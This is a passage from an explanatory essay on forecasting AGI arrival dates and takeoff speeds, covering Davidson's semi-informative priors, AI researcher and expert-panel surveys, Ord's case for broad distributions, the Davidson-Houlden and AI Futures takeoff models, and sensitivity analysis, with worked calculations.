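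Davidson thinks 20% is too high for a prior of this kind. In 1956, the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, but ambitious research projects rarely succeed so quickly. The result also depends on how long each attempt is assumed to last, which is arbitrary. Changing the length from one year to one month raises the chance of success within the first ten years from 91% to 99%, and changing it to two years lowers the chance to 83%.

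His solution is to choose the first year's probability by looking at comparable projects, which is why he calls the resulting priors "semi-informative". Suppose the first year's probability is 1/N. With Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures should lower expectations, the chance of success within the next m years, after n years of failure, is

P = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. If N is 300, the chance of AGI by 2036, as seen from 2020, is 16 / (299 + 64 + 16), or 4.2%.

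The hard part is then choosing a *reference class*, a set of past cases similar enough to be informative. Davidson considers four, and the table below shows three of them. Its last column is calculated from the formula.

| Reference class | First-year probability | AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% |
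| The same, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4.2% |
| The same, lowest defensible value | 1/3000 | 0.5% |
| Technologies that transformed work and society | at most 1/130 | at most 7.7% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | 6.4% |

Davidson considers the ambitious technologies most relevant, but his 11 examples, which took a median of 75 years, all succeeded, so he has to correct for the projects that failed. His best data are on mathematical conjectures, which he considers least relevant. He settles on a first-year probability of about 1/300 and regards anything from 1/1000 to 1/100 as reasonable. That range gives a probability of AGI by 2036 between 1.5% and 8.9%.

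The start date matters a great deal under Laplace's rule. Moving it from 1956 to 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, raises the chance of arrival by 2036 from 20% to 43%. Moving it to 1800 lowers the chance to 7%. With a first-year probability of 1/300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance only from 4.2% to 4.8%, because someone who always expected a long wait learns little from a few decades of failure.

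Years are also a crude measure of effort. As one alternative, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers as one attempt to build AGI. Because the field has grown faster than research in general, this raises his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%. Counting each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest AI system raises it to 15%, partly because a later start date makes more sense on that measure. After averaging the approaches and reserving 10% for the possibility that AGI can never be built, he estimates an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and a 20% chance by 2100.

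### How trend evidence overrides the prior

Davidson's prior suits a person who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much research people are doing and that AGI doesn't exist yet. If 2026 ends without AGI, Laplace's rule will give a 12% chance that it arrives by 2036, down from 20% in 2020, mainly because fewer years remain. Anyone who had watched AI improve over those six years would have raised their estimate. Davidson says that his method leaves out how close AI is to AGI and how fast it is getting there, and that some people consider this the most important evidence.

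A forecaster who starts with a prior of 8% that AGI will arrive by 2036 can reach 50% on fairly modest evidence. The prior odds are 8 to 92, so the evidence has to be 11.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by then as if it isn't. Three independent surprises, each 2.5 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036, would be more than enough, but surprises about AI, like the benchmark results in the 2022 tournament, are seldom independent.

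Forecasters often estimate a date by extending a trend to a level they think matters. The AI Futures Project does this with time horizons. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 months for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland. Kokotajlo also cut the horizon at an 80% success rate that he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. These changes and newer data moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

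Even if the horizon trend continues unchanged, a simplified calculation gives arrival dates from mid-2029 to mid-2031, depending on the inputs. In May 2026, METR measured an 80% horizon of about 3.1 hours. If a working year is 2,000 hours, a one-year horizon is 9.3 doublings away, which takes 37 months at 4 months per doubling and 51 months at 5.5. Reaching a three-year horizon at the slower rate takes 60 months. Kokotajlo's date is earlier because the project's model allows progress to accelerate. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that people strongly disagree about how much the horizon trend will steepen, and that this disagreement can lead to vastly different predictions.

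Trends can also stop, and then the prior becomes useful again. But a historical rate can become obsolete, as the rate for solving mathematical conjectures has. The 1/170 in Davidson's table is the rate for human mathematicians. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026, so 1/170 is no longer a sensible basis for forecasting when a conjecture will be solved.

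### What researchers said in 2023, and how wording changed it

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. The 2,778 people who took part in autumn 2023, about 15% of those invited, had all published at leading AI venues. The survey described full human-level AI in two ways. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked the same about every *occupation*. Both concerned what would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it.

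| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 69-year gap between the two medians is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, and a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, or nearly every job. Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap but offer several possibilities. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all occupations, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name a job likely to be among the last to go. Thinking of particular jobs may have made full automation seem more distant. Some people may also have answered about adoption, despite instructions not to.

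The forecasts also depended on the form of the question. Half the respondents gave the probability that a milestone would be reached within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. On the question about tasks, the first group's 50% point was about 2057, 34 years away, and the second group's was about 2040, 17 years away. The published forecast of 2047 gives the two groups equal weight. The 17-year gap between the groups is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved earlier since 2022. That move still seems real, since even 2057 is earlier than the combined forecast from 2022.

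The answers were also inconsistent across questions. Respondents expected that AI would take 27 years to be able to solve long-standing mathematical problems, such as a Millennium Prize problem. That was three years longer than they gave for machines to do *every* task better than people, which would presumably include mathematics. A survey date like 2047 is therefore a rough average of answers that many people gave quickly, and shouldn't be treated as accurate to within a few years.

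### The expert panel of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of a wave that ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The wave used a more exact definition of AGI than most surveys do. To count as AGI, a commercially available system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

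The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

These dates are conditional, so a reader who wants the plain probability has to multiply by 80%. For experts this gives about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% only in the late 2050s, and anyone who quotes 2050 as the experts' median has dropped a condition worth several years. (The medians may come from different people, so the multiplication is approximate.)

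An answer to the question is also a forecast of what panelists will agree on, which can differ from what is true. In an earlier wave, forecasters estimated what share of the panel would choose each of several descriptions of AI progress at the end of 2030. Someone certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a fifth of the panel to call it rapid, so that estimate isn't a probability of rapid progress. A comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes how the organisation revised its report after critics pointed out this confusion. For AGI, the wording probably makes the forecast dates somewhat later, since a majority may take time to accept that the threshold has been crossed.

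The same wave repeated a question from summer 2025 about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. Respondents used a ten-level scale on which level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

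The survey's forecasts for the near future were soon out of date. At the start of the survey, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The median expert expected eight hours by 2030, but at a doubling time of 4 to 5.5 months, a model would reach that around the end of 2026.

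Progress in mathematics has exceeded expectations by much more. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd cites a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers whose median date for such a result was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published its AI's solution to one of the prize problems. Todd had given a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027.

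But this doesn't mean that AI has met the panel's definition of AGI. That definition requires success in every mainly non-physical occupation, so the job at which AI is worst determines when AI meets it. AI can surpass nearly all mathematicians at solving open problems and still be unable to do some office job from start to finish. Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on economic output or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. Even the AI Futures Project, whose forecast dates are among the earliest, does not think AI can automate all white-collar work yet.

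The panel's 2050 estimate nevertheless looks late to the extent that it relied on expectations about technical skill that AI has already exceeded. If panelists chose 2050 because they expect the last few occupations to take decades to automate, the results in mathematics give them less reason to change their estimate.

### Should everyone's distribution be broad?

Toby Ord argues in an essay for Forethought that forecasters should respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a broad distribution over arrival dates. A forecaster with a narrow distribution must think it very unlikely that equally able people who disagree are seeing things more clearly, but Ord says they are about half the time. These people also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

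He adds that many of the people known for early or late dates have broad distributions. Earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's distribution for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks peaked in 2028, but its median was 2030 and its 80% interval ran from 2027 to after 2050. (An 80% interval leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability.) Ord's distribution is for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that is doubling the rate of scientific progress. It has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

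Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty, and about half from differences between experts. If, for example, each expert's distribution has a standard deviation of 10 years and the experts' central dates also have a standard deviation of 10 years, the combined distribution has a standard deviation of √(100 + 100), or about 14 years, because variances add. Accounting for this disagreement would therefore make a typical expert's distribution about 40% wider.

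The logarithmic score also penalizes distributions that are too wide. Suppose one forecaster spreads probability evenly over the next 100 years, giving each year 1%, while another puts 90% on a particular decade and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 90 years. If AGI arrives in that decade, the first forecaster's penalty is 4.6 and the second's is 2.4. If it arrives in one of the other 90 years, the first's penalty is still 4.6, but the second's is 6.8. The concentrated forecast has the lower expected penalty whenever the decade has more than about a 50% chance of being right, so a forecaster with good evidence for that decade should expect a worse score from staying broad out of modesty.

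Ord's argument is strongest when the people who disagree have seen the same evidence. Several of the forecasts he cites, including the researcher survey, date from 2023, so the disagreement among them is a poor guide to how uncertain a person should be after three more years of results. It also helps to know why people disagree. Epoch AI traces a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, who has argued for much later dates, to their disagreement over whether benchmarks are a good measure of progress towards human-level AI. Instead of simply averaging their dates, a forecaster can look for evidence on that question, for example by checking whether AI does as well in real jobs as its scores suggest.

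The events of late 2026 give some support to both sides. In November, Lifland and colleagues gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, if there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay had put about 28% on arrival by January 2029. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace. Someone who holds Ord's distribution, which puts only about 10% on the first three years, can't dismiss that estimate just because experts have always disagreed.

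Yet the same episode shows why narrow distributions are risky. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the team's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the team now thinks it is. After such a surprise, the team has reason to doubt its new dates too, and the next surprise could be in the other direction. It seems reasonable to move a good deal of probability into the next few years while keeping a substantial share for much later dates.

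### Long right tails and the trouble with a single year

Nearly all these distributions are lopsided, with a peak in the near future and a long tail to the right. One reason is that AGI can't arrive in the past but could be arbitrarily far away. Another is that people's uncertainty about the speed of progress is multiplicative. If a forecaster expects AGI in 10 years but could be wrong about the speed by a factor of four in either direction, the range is 2.5 to 40 years, which extends 30 years above the estimate but only 7.5 below it.

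Not knowing the yearly chance of AGI also lengthens the tail. At a fixed 1/66 a year, the chance of still having no AGI after a century is 22%. Under Laplace's rule, which starts with the same 1/66 for the first year, it is 65/165, or 39%, because each year of failure makes it more likely that the problem is hard.

A forecaster can produce the same shape by combining a few scenarios. The numbers here are purely illustrative.

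| Scenario | Weight | AGI by 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current trends continue | 50% | 60% | 95% | 99% |
| Progress slows markedly | 35% | 10% | 45% | 80% |
| AI hits a major obstacle | 15% | 1% | 10% | 30% |
| Weighted total | | 34% | 65% | 82% |

The median is around 2035, but there is an 18% chance that AGI comes after 2060 or never. Almost all of that 18% comes from the scenarios in which trends break, so measuring the current trends more precisely would hardly reduce it. To reduce it, the forecaster would need evidence about whether the trends will last.

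No single year describes such a distribution well. Kokotajlo's earlier distribution peaked in 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Most people would have taken his median of 2030 to mean something like "between three and five years", as Ord puts it, but he gave a 10% chance to a wait of more than 25 years. The average can be even less useful. Under Laplace's rule, the average wait is infinite because the tail shrinks so slowly.

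People also tend to treat a named year as a deadline. Many media outlets reported *AI 2027* as a precise prediction, although its authors meant it as an illustrative scenario, and Ord expects that some people will treat the whole field as discredited if 2027 passes uneventfully. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving two points on the distribution instead of a single year. Combining the 2023 survey's questions about tasks and occupations gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

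## How models turn assumptions into a range of takeoff speeds

Forecasters can't infer how long takeoff will last from an arrival date, which only marks when it could begin. Nobody has observed a takeoff, so people build models to estimate its speed. They write down what drives AI progress, choose a range of values for each quantity they can't measure, and calculate the resulting range of speeds. Of the two models examined here, one isolates a single feedback loop and needs only a few lines of arithmetic, while the other covers the whole path from today's coding tools to superintelligence.

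### AI that improves its own software

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, start from the moment a company fully automates its AI research, meaning it can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast as a person. They hold the company's hardware fixed from then on and consider only software, which includes algorithms, training data and anything else that gets more out of the same chips.

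Better software gives the company more AI researchers, or better ones, on the same hardware, and those researchers improve the software further. Whether this cycle speeds up or slows down depends on which of two effects is stronger. Extra research labour makes progress faster, but researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of software performance takes more work.

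Two numbers describe these effects. The first, p, is how many times the pace of progress would double if research labour suddenly doubled. Davidson and Houlden's median for p is 0.3, so twice the labour raises the pace by a factor of 2^0.3, or about 23%. The gain is small partly because people working in parallel get in each other's way, and partly because research also needs computing power for experiments. Davidson and Houlden represent these limits by 0.6 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.3.

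The second number, r, is the returns to software R&D: how many times software doubles for each doubling of the total research effort so far. When software doubles, so does the research labour, which multiplies the pace by 2^p. Meanwhile, the remaining improvements have become harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^(p/r). Each doubling therefore takes

2^(p/r) ÷ 2^p = 2^(p(1/r − 1))

times as long as the last. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant. If r is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before.

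Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months, and their median estimate is that full automation makes software progress eight times as fast. The first doubling then takes about 11.4 days. If r is 0.6, the exponent is 0.3 × (1/0.6 − 1) = 0.2, so each doubling takes 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as long as the last. If r is 3, the exponent is −0.2, and each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. The table gives the length of each doubling in days, including for their median r of 1.2.

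| Doubling | r = 0.6 | r = 1.2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 2nd | 13.1 | 11.0 | 9.9 |
| 3rd | 15.0 | 10.6 | 8.6 |
| 4th | 17.3 | 10.3 | 7.5 |
| 5th | 19.8 | 9.9 | 6.5 |
| 6th | 22.8 | 9.6 | 5.7 |

By the sixth doubling, the pace has halved in the first column and doubled in the last. At the median r, it has risen by less than a fifth.

If r stayed at 3 forever, doubling times would shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 88 days. Even an r of 1.2 would produce infinitely good software in 335 days. Davidson and Houlden avoid this by putting a ceiling on how good software can get. They lower r by the same amount with each doubling, so that it reaches zero at the ceiling. (The table ignores this decline, which is small over six doublings.) If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling, and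 progress slows from then on. If it starts at 3, progress accelerates for two-thirds of them.

They estimate that the ceiling is 6 to 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) away. A person's brain does perhaps 10^24 operations while learning over a lifetime, and they assume that training the first fully automated researcher will take 10^28. AI training could therefore become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched the efficiency of human learning, or between 2 and 6 orders of magnitude allowing for uncertainty. They add another 4 to 10 for improvements on human learning, such as better teaching material and algorithms free of the brain's physical constraints. They acknowledge that much of this is guesswork.

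The size of the initial speed-up is also uncertain. When asked directly, five AI researchers gave answers that imply about a tenfold speed-up in software progress. Their separate estimates for each source of improvement combine to give 28. A simple economic formula gives 15 for 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, because the extra researchers multiply the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems may already have made the easiest improvements by then.

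### Drawing the inputs at random

The model now has four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software R&D (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Orders of magnitude to the software ceiling | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Effect of extra research labour (p) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Davidson and Houlden turn these ranges into probabilities by *Monte Carlo sampling*. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the resulting doublings and records how much progress fits into a year. It repeats this many times, and the probability of an outcome is the share of runs in which it happens.

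The forecaster also has to choose how likely each value within a range is. For the distance to the ceiling, Davidson and Houlden make every value equally likely. For the other three inputs, they make every *doubling* equally likely, so the initial speed-up is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 as between 16 and 32. Under this rule, about 58% of the draws for r are above 1, which is why they say software progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump.

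They report the results in years of progress at the recent pace. Three years of progress separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT, and another three separated ChatGPT from OpenAI's o3. Because they attribute only half of recent progress to software and hold hardware fixed, three years of overall progress requires six years of software progress. The model gives about a 60% chance that at least three years of overall progress will happen within one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten will.

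A much simpler calculation that leaves out the feedback loop gives nearly the same figures. It assumes that the initial speed-up lasts all year, with no acceleration, slowdown or ceiling. Fitting three years of progress into one then takes a speed-up of at least 6, and fitting in ten years takes at least 20. The table compares the share of draws that meet each threshold with the full model's results.

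| Progress | Within | Initial speed-up alone | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 60% | 57% |
| 10 years or more | 1 year | 17% | 18% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 21% | 41% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 0% | 12% |

Over a full year, the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down or hit the ceiling. The feedback loop matters much more for the four-month results. The 57% therefore depends mainly on the initial speed-up, while the chance of a takeoff lasting weeks or months depends more on r.

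### Why the output range reflects only what went in

Davidson and Houlden conclude that AI progress won't be 30 times as fast over a whole year unless AI research undergoes a major paradigm shift. No run of their model could have produced a different result, because they assumed that the ceiling on AI progress was at most 16 years of progress away. The conclusion may well be right, but it is only as well supported as that assumption.

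The width of an input range can matter as much as its middle. Suppose someone agrees that the most likely initial speed-up is about 8 but considers only values from 4 to 16. In the simple calculation above, the median stays the same, but the chance of ten years of progress in one year falls from 17% to zero and the chance of three years rises from 60% to 71%.

Running the simulation more times gives a more accurate calculation of what the inputs imply, but it doesn't make the inputs any more likely to be right. With 10,000 runs, chance variation in the draws moves an 18% result by less than one percentage point either way. Davidson and Houlden say that readers should take at most one significant figure seriously.

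The form of the model also affects the results. In one variant, Davidson and Houlden start from AI that only slightly speeds up research and let its contribution grow over five years. This requires a higher median for r, 1.7, because the main version had lowered r to account for improvements made before full automation. The variant also moves the ceiling further away. The chance of ten years of progress in one year nearly doubles, to 32%. Davidson and Houlden say that their broad conclusion still holds, since that much progress in a year remains less likely than not, but the increase would matter to anyone planning for an extreme takeoff.

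The model doesn't account for hardware, which would probably keep improving and make takeoff faster, or for pauses that companies might take to check that their systems were safe, which would make it slower. Davidson and Houlden also leave out the possibilities that a radically new way of building AI emerges or that the current approach stops working soon after full automation, so they expect to have underestimated the chance of extreme results in both directions. The model describes AI by a single number for its usefulness in AI research, so it can't show how soon the same systems would surpass people at medicine or politics.

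The evidence on r has grown since 2025. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers an accelerating loop more likely than he used to, but thinks it "could still go either way".

### From automated coding to superintelligence

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, also contains a feedback loop, but it starts earlier and lets computing power grow. The first of its three stages runs from the present to the Automated Coder. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes all human researchers at the company obsolete. The third ends with superintelligence, defined as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

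The second stage depends largely on *research taste*, which is skill at choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but the company soon runs short of computing power to run them. Better taste gets more out of each experiment, so it can keep speeding up research after faster coding has stopped helping much. In the August 2026 version described by the AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland's median estimate was that a top researcher gets about four times as much value from an experiment as a median researcher does.

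By the model's third stage, AI has automated both coding and taste. Improvements in taste alone could then make each doubling of the research speed-up take less time than the last. Whether they do depends on how much better top researchers are than median ones, how quickly AI's taste improves as effective compute (training computation adjusted for better software) grows, and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, so taste alone would not sustain an acceleration. But the doublings got shorter in 38% of his runs. The 20% isn't comparable with the factors in Davidson and Houlden's model, because it describes doublings of the speed-up rather than of software itself.

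Takeoff can still be fast without that acceleration, because the company keeps adding computing power. Lifland's inputs gave a 26% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in less than a year and a 43% chance in less than three. When self-improvement fizzles out in this model, superintelligence arrives later, once there is more hardware, whereas in Davidson and Houlden's model progress would keep slowing down.

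The two sets of probabilities measure different things, although the models start from similar points. Davidson and Houlden say their automated researcher is probably closer to a superhuman coder than to AI with the taste of the best researchers. But their model estimates how much progress happens in a year, while the AI Futures Model estimates how long it takes to reach a particular level of capability. A forecaster could consistently accept both the first model's 57% and the second's 26% if they think three years of progress is often not enough to reach superintelligence.

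### Three ways to date the Automated Coder

The first stage requires a projection of effective compute, which the AI Futures Project bases on expected growth in hardware and staff, and on AI's own contribution to research. It also requires an *anchor*, a way to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. The Automated Coder arrives when projected effective compute reaches that level.

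The original anchor was the trend in time horizon, and the result depends heavily on the trend's shape. In December 2025, Kokotajlo's date was five years later, in 2034, if he assumed steady exponential growth in the horizon instead of faster-than-exponential growth.

One of the two anchors added in August 2026 uses the leading AI company's revenue, which has risen tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecaster guesses how much revenue a company will have when it first builds an Automated Coder, then uses this trend to estimate the capability required. The connection is loose because revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers.

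The team's preferred anchor is *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so AI's contribution is the uplift minus 1. If that contribution grows exponentially, the time until the Automated Coder is

doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 in August 2026, a doubling time of 5 months and an Automated Coder at an uplift of 20. AI's contribution, which is the uplift minus 1, therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂ 19, or about 4.25, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, which leads to May 2028 if we count from August 16, 2026, when Lifland and colleagues published.

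None of these inputs comes directly from a measurement. METR's study of programmers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their uplift at 4 in April 2026. Their earlier and later answers imply a doubling time of about two months, which the AI Futures Project lengthened to 3.5 months because the later survey followed an unusually capable model. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower. The table shows how changing one input at a time moves his date.

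| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Months from August 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |
| Uplift now of 1.5 | 26 | October 2028 |
| Uplift now of 1.04 | 44 | Spring 2030 |

The method's main attraction is that even a very large error in today's uplift moves the date by only about two years, because exponential growth makes up the difference in a few more doublings. For the same reason, the forecast depends on the growth continuing, and the evidence for that growth consists of employees' impressions over less than a year.

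The full model is more flexible than this formula. It lets the doubling time shorten as AI takes over more coding tasks, and it allows for changes in the growth of computing power and staff. It then combines the three anchors in a *weighted mixture*. If the anchors give probabilities P₁, P₂ and P₃ that the Automated Coder arrives by some date, and the forecaster gives them weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ that add up to 1, the combined probability is

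P = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃

If three hypothetical anchors give probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40%, and their weights are 50%, 30% and 20%, the mixture gives 30% + 15% + 8% = 53%. If one anchor pointed to 2028 and another to 2036, a mixture would keep some probability around each date, whereas averaging the dates would give 2032, which neither anchor supports.

The three anchors gave similar dates, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if three separate teams had reached it. The same people chose the inputs for all three anchors, and they acknowledge that they may have subconsciously leaned towards their existing views. Lifland had also seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his own uplift inputs.

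### What the full model produced, and what it omits

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues published the following dates for the Automated Coder. They assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and the dates include each person's adjustments to the model's output.

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
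| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

All three used the same model and knew the same public evidence, yet their medians are up to 26 months apart and their 90% dates up to 40 years apart. Readers can use the model to find which inputs and adjustments cause these differences, but not to determine whose are right.

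The August version also made takeoff slower. The earlier version assumed that better software took effect immediately, but a company usually has to train a new model to benefit from it. Simulating these training runs reduced the chance of a very fast takeoff. Davidson and Houlden had tested a similar change by assuming that a company must use some of its software gains to shorten its training runs, and their results barely changed. The effect of retraining therefore seems to depend on how a modeller represents it.

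The AI Futures Project lists several other omissions, including AI's contribution to designing and manufacturing chips, which could shorten a long takeoff considerably. The model also assumes that the supply of training data improves in step with algorithms, though data could become a bottleneck. Halstead adds that real research has many more steps than the model does, any of which could slow a very fast takeoff, and that companies might not be able to hand over as much coding to AI if it is hard to make trustworthy.

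In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's assessment that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress 1.7 times as fast, a speed-up their model had given a very low probability. They discarded the runs that didn't match this estimate, and in the remaining runs the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the median date moved later, because many of the runs this excluded had AI's contribution growing faster than the two figures imply.

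Filtering is a quick way to use new evidence, but here it makes the forecast depend on a small group of runs with unusual combinations of inputs. People rarely have good evidence about the extremes of the ranges they choose, so those combinations are among the least reliable parts of the model. Filtering also can't add what the model left out. If progress sped up for a reason the model doesn't contain, some runs would still match the new figure by accident, but the later dates they predict would be unreliable. The team looked for the cause of its error in both the inputs and the model's form but reached no strong conclusion.

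METR's evidence also covers only AI research, while the last part of the model covers all other fields. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that the model treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that matches top experts in every field as just another research milestone. People who expect a slower takeoff often argue that this step requires data from outside AI research, which may be slow to collect. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but hasn't studied it closely. The modelers call their conversion from research ability to general ability very rough, so the model is a better guide to when AI might automate AI research than to how soon superintelligence would follow.

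## Which assumptions move a takeoff forecast most

Takeoff models can have dozens of inputs, but a few usually have most of the effect on the result. *Sensitivity analysis* means changing a model's inputs to see which ones affect the result most. Forecasters can use it to find where better evidence would help most, and it can help explain why two people using the same model get different answers.

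### Changing one input at a time, or all of them

In the simplest method, the forecaster moves one input from a low value to a high one, keeps the others at their best guesses, and records how much the result changes. Repeating this for each input gives a ranking. The method takes little computation and is easy to follow, but the ranking can depend on the values chosen for the other inputs.

In a simple illustrative model, the length of takeoff is a distance in capability divided by the speed of progress. The distance is either 2 or 6 orders of magnitude of effective compute, and the speed is either 0.5 or 2 orders of magnitude a year.

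| | Slow progress (0.5 a year) | Fast progress (2 a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Short distance (2) | 4 years | 1 year |
| Long distance (6) | 12 years | 3 years |

Moving from the short distance to the long one adds two years if progress is fast and eight if it is slow. Statisticians call it an *interaction* when the effect of one assumption depends on another in this way. Someone who tested the distance only with fast progress would badly underestimate how much it can matter.

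Variance-based methods change all the inputs together and calculate how much of the spread in the results comes from each. If the four cases above are equally likely, the mean is 5 years and the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 17.5. Takeoff lasts 2.5 years on average at the short distance and 7.5 at the long one, and the variance of those two averages is 6.25. Distance by itself therefore explains 6.25 ÷ 17.5, or 36%, of the variance. Speed explains 51%, and the interaction explains the remaining 13%. The general formula for the share that an input X explains by itself is

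S = Var(E[Y | X]) ÷ Var(Y)

where Y is the result and E[Y | X] is its average for a given value of X. An input's *total* share also includes its interactions, which gives 49% for distance and 64% for speed. The total share shows whether a forecaster can safely stop worrying about an input, because an input that explains little by itself may still matter a great deal in combination with others.

Variance-based methods need many more runs, and the standard version assumes that the inputs are independent. A few extreme results can also dominate the variance, which is a problem when some runs reach AGI only after a century or never. A forecaster can avoid this by analysing a probability instead, such as the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year. But both methods depend on the ranges people choose, so an input with too narrow a range will look unimportant, and neither method can measure the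 effect of something the model leaves out.

### The ranking from the Full Takeoff Model

Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, which Open Philanthropy published in 2023, also divides a distance by a speed. It estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate all of them. The distance is the *effective FLOP gap*, or how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. (A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation.) Davidson's best guess is 4 orders of magnitude, but he considers anything from 1 to 8 plausible. The improvement from GPT-2 to GPT-3 suggests a gap of about 5, while comparisons of brain size and intelligence suggest about 2.

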